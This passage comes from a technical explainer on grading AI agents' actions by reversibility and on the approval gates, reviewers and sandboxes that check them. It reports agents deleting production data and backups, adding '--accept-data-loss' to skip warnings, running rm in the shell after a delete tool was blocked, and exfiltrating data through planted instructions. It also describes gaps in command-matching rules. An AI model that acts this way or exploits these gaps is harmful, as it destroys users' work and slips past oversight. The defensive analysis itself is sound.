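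Zhai and colleagues also grade whole tasks, which the other schemes don't. Their reversibility ratio is the share of tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with twelve tools, nine of them in those two classes, has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio can mislead because it counts tools, not calls. An agent with one dangerous tool among twenty scores 0.95 even if it uses that tool at every step.

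Their experiment shows that classes can be useful after an action has run. Agents worked on simulated tasks, such as planning an event, and partway through the user made a change that conflicted with something the agent had already done. One method used the classes to find the earliest conflicting action and undid only the work from that action onward. Another undid everything and started again. On a five-point quality scale, the selective method scored 3.07 and the full restart scored 3.17, a difference that could be chance. But the selective method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for the full restart. The simulated tools came with their classes already attached, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can assign the classes correctly.

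Some designs use a number in place of a class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each call from 0 to 1 using a handwritten list of ways to undo each tool's effects. An exact inverse gets a score equal to the list author's confidence in it, a compensating action has its score reduced by a fraction for what it can't restore, and an irreversible effect scores zero. A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The gate blocks anything below 0.80, so a cancellation that loses a quarter of the value is blocked because it scores at most 0.75.

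Somebody still has to choose the weights behind the number, even though it looks more precise than a class. Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service, using six models in three industries. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Most of the large gains were for weaker models handling airline bookings, and the stronger models often did worse with the gate. The task score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

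The schemes disagree most plainly about email. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to an outsider in R4, and Hsu and colleagues call external communication hard to reverse. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can counterbalance. Each view is right for some emails. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not the disclosure of a customer list to a stranger. Because the same tool can send both emails, R4 is the sensible default.

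### Ten actions graded

The grades below run from R0 to R4. Those marked "published" follow Waghmare and Sufi's specification or their registry, a public list of graded tools. Those marked "derived" apply their criteria to actions they do not grade.

| Action | Class | Basis | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a SELECT query that only reads | R0 | Published | Nothing changes |
| Edit a private file after saving a copy | R1 | Published | The agent can write the copy back |
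| Make a git commit on a local branch | R1 | Published | Moving the branch back normally restores the earlier state |
| Create a database table | R2 | Published | Deleting the table can leave a small residue |
| Refund a customer | R3 | Derived | Getting the money back depends on the customer |
| Force-push to a shared git branch | R3 | Derived | Somebody has to find the old commits |
| Change a user's access rights | R3 | Published | People may use or need the access before anyone corrects it |
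| Update rows with a general database tool | R4 | Published | The change is final at once, and the tool keeps no old values |
| Email a customer | R4 | Published | The sender can't recall what the customer has read |
| Run DROP TABLE on live data | R4 | Derived | The rows may exist nowhere else |

The file edit and the row update both overwrite something, and the saved copy of the file is the only reason they are three classes apart. If the agent can't confirm that the copy exists, the edit loses its R1 grade. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, it fell back to R4. The commit also has an exception when it completes a merge of two branches, because the usual undo doesn't restore git's record of the unfinished merge.

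A wrong charge is R2 if a refund covers the damage, but a wrong refund is harder to grade because the business has to ask for the money back and the customer may refuse. Hsu and colleagues would probably put a wrong refund in A9, which is irreversible. A shop could still reasonably let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval because it can afford to lose $50, but that is a judgment about severity.

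A normal git push adds commits to the team's shared copy of the code. A force-push replaces the branch's history with the agent's version and drops any commits missing from that version. The dropped commits usually survive for a while on a colleague's computer or on the server, but somebody must find them and combine them with the team's later work, so R3 fits. A force-push could be R1 if only the agent uses the branch and the branch's old position has been recorded. If no other copy of the dropped commits exists, it is R4.

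DROP TABLE removes a table and all its rows. R4 is the right grade until the organisation has shown that it can recover everything. A tested backup alone doesn't justify R3, because a nightly backup misses whatever customers have added since it ran. The same command deserves a lower grade on a disposable test database, while a query that begins with SELECT may need a higher one if it calls a function that writes data. The next section covers both adjustments.

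### How stable the grades are

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Its draft grades are R0 for 333 tools, R1 for 31, R2 for 18, R3 for 39 and R4 for 115. Most tools only read, and more than half of those that change something are R4.

Waghmare and Sufi compared these grades with the hints the tools' authors had supplied. They mapped read-only tools to R0 and all other open-world tools to R4. They mapped the remaining closed-world tools to R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints maps to R2, because the hints cannot express compensation.

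Of the 481 tools that could be compared, 118 got a different class from the hints than from the registry. For 61 of them, the difference changed whether approval was required. Approval would be required for 41 only under the hints and for 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 were labelled read-only by their authors but are graded R4 in the registry. If the registry is right, an organisation that relied on hints alone would get unnecessary approval requests and miss some tools that need approval.

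It may not be. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 tools with AI help and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the draft grade. Another 67 were higher and six were lower. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

| Draft grade | Tools rated | Same grade in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Agreement was good at the ends of the scale but poor in the middle. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement across the whole registry. Weighting each class by its actual share of the registry raises agreement from 51% to about 74%.

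The R1 row matters most for the approval rule. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools above the approval line, where an agent would have to ask. Across all classes, 38 of the 148 ratings crossed the line, 36 of them upwards. Instead of copying an R1 grade from a public list, an organisation should give it only after checking that its own agent can restore the earlier state in its own systems.

Some of the disagreement came from the questions described earlier, such as whether to count possible observers and who can perform the recovery. Some came from mistakes, as when the AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

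The review doesn't show how often two people would agree on a rating. AI helped draft the registry, and Sufi approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Waghmare and Sufi proposed a study with three raters but didn't carry it out, and they don't present the review as independent agreement.

Even perfect grades might not reduce the number of approval requests much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks and counted how many approval requests each policy would have produced. Requiring approval before every change would have produced 1,895. Their five-class gate would have produced 1,904, partly because it also checks for leaks through web requests. Few actions in the recordings qualified for R1, so the finer scale reduces approval requests only where an organisation has made more of its actions restorable.

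### Why reversibility does not measure severity

The registry grades one git tool R3 because it can lose the agent's record of which edits were ready for the next commit. The edits survive, and a developer might need a minute to choose them again. Ranking by class alone makes using this tool look much more dangerous than reading a hospital's patient records, which is R0.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows the same difference in real use. The company had its Claude model judge 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending a customer an email. Claude separately scored each call's risk from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved and displayed patient records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for calls that deployed fixes to production web applications. A policy that flagged only irreversible actions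 would have missed the calls that retrieved patient records. These judgments are a model's rough estimates, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

The classes also don't account for scale. Wrongly charging customers $40 each is R2 whether it happens to one customer or 100,000. Refunds can return all $4 million in the larger case, but some customers may have missed their rent in the meantime. The harm from a mistake includes whatever happens before the repair, the time and money the repair takes, and whatever the repair can't fix. Reversibility mainly concerns the last two.

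Waghmare and Sufi place every change to access or availability in R3, so their scale partly reflects severity. Switching off the checkout service might be R1 or R2 by the recovery test alone, but under R3 the agent must ask for approval. That is probably the right policy, but it means R3 mixes actions that are hard to undo with ones that are easy to undo but dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi list this as a limitation.

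Harmless calls can also become dangerous in combination. The programmer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources and send messages out. An attacker who controls some of that text can get the agent to send out the private data. Yet a mailbox search is graded R0 regardless of what the session's other tools can do. Waghmare and Sufi's gate partly accounts for this by raising any call that could send data out to R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

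A workable policy also grades each action by severity and applies the stricter of the two grades. Exporting every patient's file would then need approval, while reading one public record would not, although both actions only read data. Hsu and colleagues do something similar by recording data sensitivity, the effect on customers and the number of people affected alongside the action class.

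## Adjusting the class for the environment and the exact command

`make` is a program that builds software by following recipes in a file called a Makefile. By convention, the recipe named "clean" deletes files from earlier builds, but it can contain any commands. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe an agent that is asked to remove old build files and rebuild a program. It gets the same request in two workspaces with different Makefiles, and proposes `make clean && make` in both. In one, the command deletes only the `build` folder, which the rebuild replaces. In the other, it deletes the source code and the `.git` folder, which holds the project's version history.

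Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks like this, in which a tool that the user wants the agent to run also destroys a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the approver was a model that read only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the approver blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. Giving it the whole conversation cut the harm to 17.6% but raised the share of blocked twins to 61.8%. The extra text made the approver stricter but no better at distinguishing dangerous tasks from safe ones. It needed information about the command's effects, which the agent can get by first running the command in a copy of the environment (described in the next section).

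These tasks hide the harm on purpose, so they exaggerate how often a command is more harmful than it looks. But ordinary tools can also do more than their names suggest. An agent with a commenting tool can post `atlantis apply` in the discussion of a proposed change, and on some teams that comment triggers an automatic update to the live infrastructure. A `git push` normally uploads code, but pushing to a branch called `production` may release it to customers. The reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent blocks such comments by default and treats a push to a branch with a name like `production` as a possible release.

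### Deciding what counts as production

The quickest way to identify a production system is by its name. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. By default, this reviewer treats any host or namespace (a named group of resources) with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. Anthropic intends this as a fallback until the organisation lists its real production systems. The fallback would miss a database called `main-db` that holds live orders. The organisation's list replaces the name test unless it also keeps the default entries, so someone who lists three databases and forgets a fourth may remove the protection the name test gave the fourth.

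It is safer to decide by what would happen if the state disappeared, which depends on three things.

1. **Who depends on it.** If customers or colleagues need the state today, it is production for them. A staging server becomes production for the sales team once they use it to show the product to buyers. A folder on a laptop can qualify too, as the law professor who lost his class notes found out.
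2. **What the credentials can reach.** The agent may be wrong about which environment it is changing, as it was with the token that deleted PocketOS's production volume. Until someone has confirmed the target, the action should be graded for the most important environment that the agent's credentials can reach.
3. **Whether the backups would survive the same action.** A backup on the volume that the agent deletes is no help. Neither is one that the same credentials can delete. The dangerous `make clean` is bad for this reason, because it removes both the source code and the local history that could restore it.

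Credentials can also change during a task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account. Auto mode blocked the request. Otherwise, anyone holding the role could have reached every environment in the account, and a "staging" label would have been a poor guide to the risk.

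There is some evidence that agents don't become more careful by themselves near production. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release, and varied only the wording of each instruction. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording placed the job in a contained environment, and in 64.0% when it placed the same job on a shared or production system. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. The study used Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and stronger models may adjust more to the environment.

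Ji and colleagues also found that agents went beyond the necessary scope most often on systems that many services share. The rate was 59.8% for tasks involving deployment and traffic and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the seven other areas. Editing a traffic rule for one small service can redirect requests meant for all the others, so shared controls like this should count as production even when the task mentions only a minor service.

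### Five actions in four environments

The grid below uses Waghmare and Sufi's criteria to grade five common actions from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). The grades are derived from those criteria and have not been published. They assume that the sandbox starts from a saved image, contains invented data and has no network connection. They also assume that the developer's machine holds unsaved work, access keys and a small test database that nobody else uses, and that colleagues share the staging system, whose data the operations team can reload.

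| Action | Disposable sandbox | Developer's machine | Shared staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | R0: nothing changes | R0: nothing changes, though the files may include keys | R0: nothing changes | R0: nothing changes, though the data may be private |
| Change a schema (rename a database column) | R1: the agent can rename it back | R1: the agent can rename it back before anyone else uses it | R2: the agent can rename it back, but colleagues must repeat failed tests | R3: live software that expects the old name stops working |
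| Delete in bulk | R1: the saved image still has the data | R4: unsaved work may exist nowhere else | R3: the operations team has to reload the data | R4: recent records may exist nowhere else |
| Deploy a new version | R1: the agent can start the old version again | R1: the agent can start the old version again | R2: the agent can roll back, but colleagues lose testing time | R3: a fault interrupts the service for customers |
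| Change access rights | R1: the accounts are invented and disappear with the sandbox | R3: another program may copy a newly exposed key | R3: someone may use the access before anyone withdraws it | R3: someone may use the access on real data |

Bulk deletion gets a higher class on the developer's machine than on staging, even though most people would consider staging more important. Staging data can usually be reloaded from its source, whereas a laptop often holds the only copy of the day's work. The class drops to R1 if the agent has saved a copy first and can restore it.

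Changes to access rights start at R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, but a grader can justify a lower grade by recording that the change affects only invented accounts in a sealed sandbox. Making a private folder public is R4 because it also discloses the folder's contents.

Several other cells depend on details. Renaming a production column is R3, but dropping it deletes its values and is R4 unless someone has shown that they can restore them. A deployment is R4 if the new version immediately emails customers. The risk in staging depends on the data it holds. If the team copied in the real customer list, testing the mailing system there sends messages to real customers.

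Reading is R0 in every column, so the grid still needs a separate severity grade. Anthropic combined severity and reversibility in one scale when it reviewed flagged sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

### Rules that read the arguments

A shell or a database client can perform nearly every action in the grid, so one class for the whole tool would be too lax or too strict. Waghmare and Sufi start each tool at the class of its broadest effect, then add rules that lower the class for particular arguments. The software checks the rules in order and applies the first match. If no rule matches, the call keeps the tool's starting class.

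A rule that lowers an action's class should describe a narrow form that is known to be safe. Lowering every database query that lacks words like DELETE and DROP is risky because the rule's author may have missed a dangerous word. Lowering only queries that begin with SELECT is better but still not enough, because SELECT can call functions stored in the database as well as retrieve rows. For example, `SELECT archive_old_orders()` would run whatever is in that function, which might move or delete thousands of orders. A database account without write permission is a sounder basis for R0 than the first word of the query.

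Waghmare and Sufi tested 58 lowering rules for 40 tools in 738 checks, and every check gave the expected class. Because they derived the expected classes from the same rules, the checks show that the software follows its rules but don't test whether those rules are right.

Claude Code treats `find`, a program that lists files, as safe only in some forms. It runs `find` without asking, but in manual mode it asks the user first if the command includes `-delete`, which deletes the files found. It also asks if the command contains an unquoted wildcard such as `*`, because the shell replaces the wildcard with matching file names, and one of those files could be named `-delete`.

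Anthropic warns that rules about arguments are fragile because there are many ways to write the same command. A rule that matches `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A rule meant to restrict downloads to GitHub can fail if the address is in a variable or redirects somewhere else. Such gaps are most dangerous in rules that prohibit commands. Permissions can also be too broad. Devbox runs commands inside a prepared environment, so `devbox run *` approves any command placed after `run`, including a deletion.

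Chained commands need similar care. OpenAI's *Rules*, a guide for its coding agent Codex, gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`, which adds files to the next commit and then tries to delete the whole disk. Codex splits a simple chain like this into separate commands, checks each one and applies the strictest result. If a script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex treats the whole script as a single command that starts with `bash`. A rule about `rm` doesn't match an `rm` inside such a script, so a team that has approved all `bash` commands has in effect approved any command the script contains.

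Software that can't parse a command shouldn't treat it as harmless. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about one longer than 10,000 characters. The checker presented in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by refusing commands that it can't parse and whose text contains signs of high risk.

CARE's score also depends on where a command acts. Reading the system file that gives the operating system's version gets a low score, while adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which runs when people log in, gets a high one. Even reading a file that holds secrets gets a high score, because a password is compromised once the wrong person has seen it.

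None of this helps much with a misleading Makefile. In Wu and colleagues' tasks with hidden harm, 69.6% ended in harm when CARE checked the commands, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked them. CARE is designed to assess the text of a shell command, which looked harmless in these tasks.

### Checking git state, push destinations and targets

For some commands, the missing fact is easy to look up just before they run. `git reset --hard` returns a project's tracked files to an earlier saved version and discards any uncommitted edits. The command is R4 if there are such edits. If there are none, an agent that has recorded the branch's position can put everything back.

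Claude Code therefore runs `git status`, which lists uncommitted work, before a hard reset or a forced deletion of a folder. Anthropic passes the reviewer a note on whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. The note covers untracked files even if the project's settings normally hide them, which is sensible because git has never saved these files and can't restore them.

The class of a push also depends on who can read the destination repository, which the command doesn't show. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may disclose it to anybody. Anthropic added a check on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. By default, the reviewer trusts only destinations set up before the session began, so an agent can't make a new one trusted by adding it partway through.

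This check has a gap because Anthropic has the reviewer assume that a repository is private unless its host and name, or something in the conversation, indicate otherwise. This avoids many pointless blocks, but a fail-safe default would assume the repository is public. Rules against sending out passwords and personal data still apply, but confidential code is less well protected, so a company with public repositories should name them in the settings.

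The reviewer is stricter about deletions whose target it can't work out. A command such as `rm -rf "$DIR"` deletes whatever folder the variable `DIR` points to. If the conversation the reviewer can see doesn't show where `DIR` got its value, the reviewer blocks the command. The agent can try again with the actual path written out, or the user can name the path. Retrying takes the agent a few seconds, and the written-out path shows anyone checking the command what it would delete.

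A command may specify its target exactly and still have the wrong one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents that went ahead hit a wrong target in 9.6% of runs when the instruction identified the target exactly, and in 75.1% when the description fitted several things. It is therefore worth comparing the target with the user's own words to see whether the agent chose it by itself.

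An action can also belong in a lower class if the agent created the target itself, because deleting it is unlikely to destroy anyone else's work. By default, Claude Code's reviewer lets the agent delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the same session, but blocks it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began.

All these checks depend on what the reviewer sees. The requests that Claude Code itself sends include the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. So when the agent runs a script it has written, the reviewer can judge the script from the earlier call that contains its text, but it can't see the contents of a Makefile that already existed.

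In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a user asked for a database update with `make migrate`, and auto mode allowed it, but the recipe also dropped three tables. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the reviewer may allow risky actions when it knows too little about the environment. Keeping the files away from the reviewer protects it from planted instructions, but it also makes the reviewer's second opinion weakest on commands that run existing code.

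### Sequences of calls

An agent can leak private data through calls that all look like reads. A web address can contain data, and the site's owner receives the full address when the agent opens it. An attacker who owns `example.com` can therefore obtain a private message by persuading the agent to open `example.com/?note=` followed by the message's text.

Waghmare and Sufi's gate has a rule against such leaks, called a "session guard", which keeps a record of earlier reads and a list of approved destinations. To test the guard, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs and noted where each of several policies would have paused for human approval.

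The recorded runs came from two benchmarks: AgentDojo, which plants attackers' instructions in an agent's data, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. Planted instructions appeared in 949 runs, and in 47 of those the benchmark recorded that the attacker's goal was met. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of the 47 to a particular action. The other 1,209 runs were the harmless ones described in the previous section, where any prompt was an interruption because there was no attack to stop.

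| Policy | Harmful actions that needed approval, out of 29 | Prompts in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Every web visit graded R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The guard caught 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule and added only nine prompts. The whole gain disappeared when Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, as the fourth row shows. All 11 extra actions were in one simulated workplace, built around the chat program Slack.

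The last row shows that grading every web visit R4, regardless of what the agent had read, caught the same 29 actions as the guard with only seven more prompts. In these recordings, nearly all the benefit came from recognising that a web request can send data out, and very little came from tracking earlier reads. A read/write rule that counted web requests as writes might have done about as well.

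Memory could matter more for an agent that browses a lot before it touches anything private, since the guard would not interrupt that browsing. It could matter less for a coding agent, which reads files almost from the start, so the guard would soon prompt for approval of every web address not on the approved list. The replay used an empty list, and an organisation that added the sites its developers use every day should get fewer prompts.

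The replay has other limits. All the recordings came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old. Waghmare and Sufi didn't run the agents again, so nobody knows what would have happened after a refusal. The sample was also small, with only 29 actions, which were chosen because they could be traced.

The guard also tracks only one kind of sequence, a read followed by a possible disclosure. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could split a harmful change into several commands that each look harmless, and CARE would not detect it because it evaluates each command separately. Even without an attacker, an agent that deletes ten records at a time, a thousand times, has carried out a bulk deletion in calls that each look small. A policy can catch this by keeping a running total for the session and raising the class when the total passes a limit.

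## Making actions reversible before they run

A saved copy can lower an overwrite from R4 to R1, as in the graded examples. Teams can often keep such copies or delay deletions, and then let the agent act without asking for approval. Because these protections are built into storage and tools, they also protect against mistakes by people.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the harmful cases with a known recovery outcome, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, for example with one git command. Permanent losses are probably rarer than this in ordinary use, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly recovered.

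### Delayed deletion and deletion protection

With delayed or "soft" deletion, a system hides an item and marks it as deleted, but keeps its contents until a deadline. In a database, developers can add a `deleted_at` column and have their software ignore any row with a date in that column. A scheduled job then removes those rows for good after, say, 30 days. Railway's 48-hour delay does the same for whole volumes.

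Delaying a deletion can lower it from R4 to R1 if the agent can cancel the deletion on its own and nothing uses the item in the meantime. Hiding a live production volume is still at least R3, because the service that needs it stops immediately.

The delay must be longer than it takes someone to notice the harm. In the cases Zhong and colleagues could classify, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and the rest never did. Those who never noticed had typically had their credentials quietly copied in an attack, which a delay does not help with. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, but with that delay, a deletion late on a Friday afternoon becomes final before anyone returns to work on Monday.

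Someone also has to be able to erase data permanently, to save space or because a customer has asked for it. The purge command that does this is R4, and making ordinary deletion reversible adds little safety if the agent can also run the purge.

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a storage system reject every deletion until someone turns the setting off. Deleting then takes two commands, and the team can withhold the command that turns off protection from the agent, though the deletion itself is no easier to undo. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Turning off protection for only one folder would have limited the damage. In other reports, the agent's own software blocked its delete tool, so the agent ran `rm` in the shell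 instead. The protection therefore belongs in the storage system, where the agent's credentials can't turn it off.

### Snapshots and separate backups

A snapshot is a copy of some state at one moment. Before a snapshot can lower a call to R1, Waghmare and Sufi require the organisation to declare what the snapshot saves, how to restore it and how long the copy will be kept. The software must then confirm that the copy exists before the call runs, and put a reference to it in the audit log. The lower grade covers only what the copy contains. For example, saving a private file doesn't lower the grade of a command that edits the file and also sends a payment, because the copy can't reverse the payment.

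Waghmare and Sufi simulated such copies when they replayed recorded runs, and the copies removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in harmless runs. Only 15 of the 59 recorded file appends met the conditions, and 14 of those were in runs with planted instructions. The recordings mostly involve tasks such as bookings and payments, so a coding agent that often edits private files should benefit more.

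An agent can destroy the backups along with the original, as happened at PocketOS. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions another agent that deleted an Amazon RDS database and its snapshots. An agent can also delete git history. Zhong and colleagues point out that this history is incomplete too, because git skips files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

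The usual way to protect backups from the agent is to keep them in a second account whose credentials it never holds. The agent's account can add backups but can't delete or overwrite them. This typically lowers a deletion's grade only from R4 to R3, because a person has to restore the data.

The backup also has to be recent. A nightly backup misses any changes made after it runs. Point-in-time recovery preserves most of them by keeping a running log, which staff can use to rebuild the database as it stood at any chosen moment. Not every provider offers it. In November 2026, Prisma's documentation still listed it as an upcoming feature of the company's hosted database.

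### Removing the dangerous command

Prisma went further with its database tool and removed the commands that had caused the trouble. Madden explains on the company's blog that older versions had a command, `prisma migrate reset`, which wiped the database so that a developer could start again. Those versions suggested the command whenever a database got into a state they couldn't handle, and agents followed the suggestion.

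Warnings did not help much because the error messages named the option that skipped them, `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to make a command succeed could add it. In one case, a request about a single field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at production and the tool did not check for this.

Prisma tried milder fixes first. Version 6.5 stopped offering resets, and version 6.15 blocked the most destructive commands from any agent it detected until a human consented. Version 8, which has no reset command, is still a release candidate, but developers who install Prisma now get it by default.

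Prisma 8 also drops the shadow database that led to the Supabase deletion. Prisma now plans a migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) by comparing two written descriptions of the structure, without connecting to any database. Each database stores a marker showing which description it matches, and each migration records the description it starts from. If the two descriptions differ, Prisma stops before changing anything.

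Madden presents the marker as protection against a wrong connection string, but it only works if staging and production are at different versions. The two often match just after a release, and a migration meant for staging would then pass the check on production.

Developers can still lose data through Prisma's `db update` command, which the *db update* documentation page restricts to databases whose migration history nobody needs, such as development and staging copies. The command prompts the user about each table or field whose data would be lost. An agent that can't respond to prompts must name each one in a flag, such as `--delete Legacy`, or the command fails, even with a general `--confirm`. The error message lists the flags to add, so an agent can copy them just as it copied `--accept-data-loss`. But the command now names what it will destroy, so a reviewer or an approval rule can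 check it. Prisma also labels the destructive steps in each migration.

Madden concedes that none of this stops an agent that holds the production password from connecting to the database directly. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations remotely and takes a backup first, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the password. Madden gives no figures on whether the changes have reduced deletions.

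### Running the command before deciding on it

For a command like `make clean`, whose text hides what it does, Wu and colleagues built CAPER (Consequence-Aware Permission). The agent works in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Whenever the agent proposes a shell command, CAPER goes through these steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off, and traces the files the command touches and the connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
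3. It condenses the trace into a short report, which covers changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reads of passwords or keys. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace.
4. A separate model reads the report alongside the user's task and the conversation, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the result and passes the output to the agent, without running the command again. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

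In one test, an agent ran a project script called `check-deps.py`, which sounds like a routine dependency check. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact outside servers, so the model blocked it. In the `make migrate` case from the previous section, the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. After the block, the agent backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left all the tables intact.

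Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 682 tasks from *SABER* (2026) and on YoloFS-Ext, the set of 102 tasks with hidden harm and their safe counterparts. *SABER* puts coding agents in a working project and scores their actions and the state they leave the project in, rather than whether they refuse. Some of its tasks contain an attacker's instructions, some make it easy to err on a reasonable request, and in others the user asks for something that the state of the project makes dangerous. Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six systems, including CARE and Claude Code's auto mode.

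| | *SABER*: ended in harm | *SABER*: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Six other systems | 14.8–21.2% | 44.0–54.1% | 35.3–94.1% | 0–15.7% (five systems) |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The low rate of false blocks comes from observing a command's effects instead of predicting them. When the same model predicted the effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A weaker model with CAPER's report also blocked few safe twins, but 33.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, so preventing harm also depends on how capable the model reading the report is.

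CAPER's advantage was much smaller on deletions than overall, and it roughly tied with the best alternative there. On *SABER*'s data-destruction tasks, 14.3% ended in harm with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode. On the file-destruction tasks, the rates were 10.6% with CAPER and 8.5% with CARE. Each gap amounts to about one task. CAPER reduced harm most on code tampering, from 16.7% without approval to 2.6%, and on leaks, from 27.2% to 4.3%.

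Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext themselves and corrected *SABER*'s scoring to remove false alarms. Under the original scoring, CAPER's rate was 9.0%, still below the next best system's 16.0%. The model takes a median of 3.2 seconds to decide on a command, about the same as without the report. The sandbox adds about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

CAPER can restore only the container's files, which is a larger problem for production. If an agent proposes to delete rows from a database on another server while the network is off, the command fails to connect and the report contains nothing about the rows. Turning the network on lets the command delete the rows before the model decides. *SABER* doesn't fill this gap, because its sandboxes leave out cloud permissions, long-running services and systems with many users. The results therefore apply mainly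 to project folders.

Previewing a change to a live database requires a copy of that database. Prisma's planned service would make the copy and test each migration on it first. The copy contains real customers' data, so an agent that can read it needs the same privacy limits as an agent that can read the production database.

### Running first and reviewing afterwards

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer on top of the computer's ordinary file storage that lets the user decide at the end of a session whether to keep the agent's changes. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and shows the agent the new version, while the real file stays as it was. The agent can't commit its own changes, so the user reviews one list of everything added, changed, deleted or renamed, then commits or discards it.

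YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and tells the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier one. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, and Claude Code undid the damage in eight. In one of the other three, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for normal deployment behaviour. The real files were still safe, as long as the user spotted the problem in the list of changes.

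On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and about as many tasks succeeded.

YoloFS did worse in Wu and colleagues' tests, where 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks counted as harmful. The agent never rolled back its changes in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. But Wu and colleagues scored the agent's files before any human review, so the 35.3% is better read as the share of tasks that would still have left harm for a reviewer to catch.

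The idea of running an action first and checking it later goes back at least to *GoEX*, in which Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people can judge an outcome more easily than the code that would produce it. Their system, GoEx, runs the agent's action, then lets the user keep or undo it. To make undo possible, it might copy an email before deleting it. Storing every intermediate state takes a lot of resources, so GoEx groups actions and saves the state at chosen points. Where undo is impossible, it limits what the agent may do, for example by letting it read email but not send any.

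YoloFS holds file changes back, but GoEx acts on the user's real accounts, so other people can see a mistake or build on it before the user has checked anything.

### When undoing an action destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens if a colleague keeps working after the agent's mistake. An agent edited a small text file, in some trials someone else then edited it too, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. They used four versions of the file, with the same result for all four:

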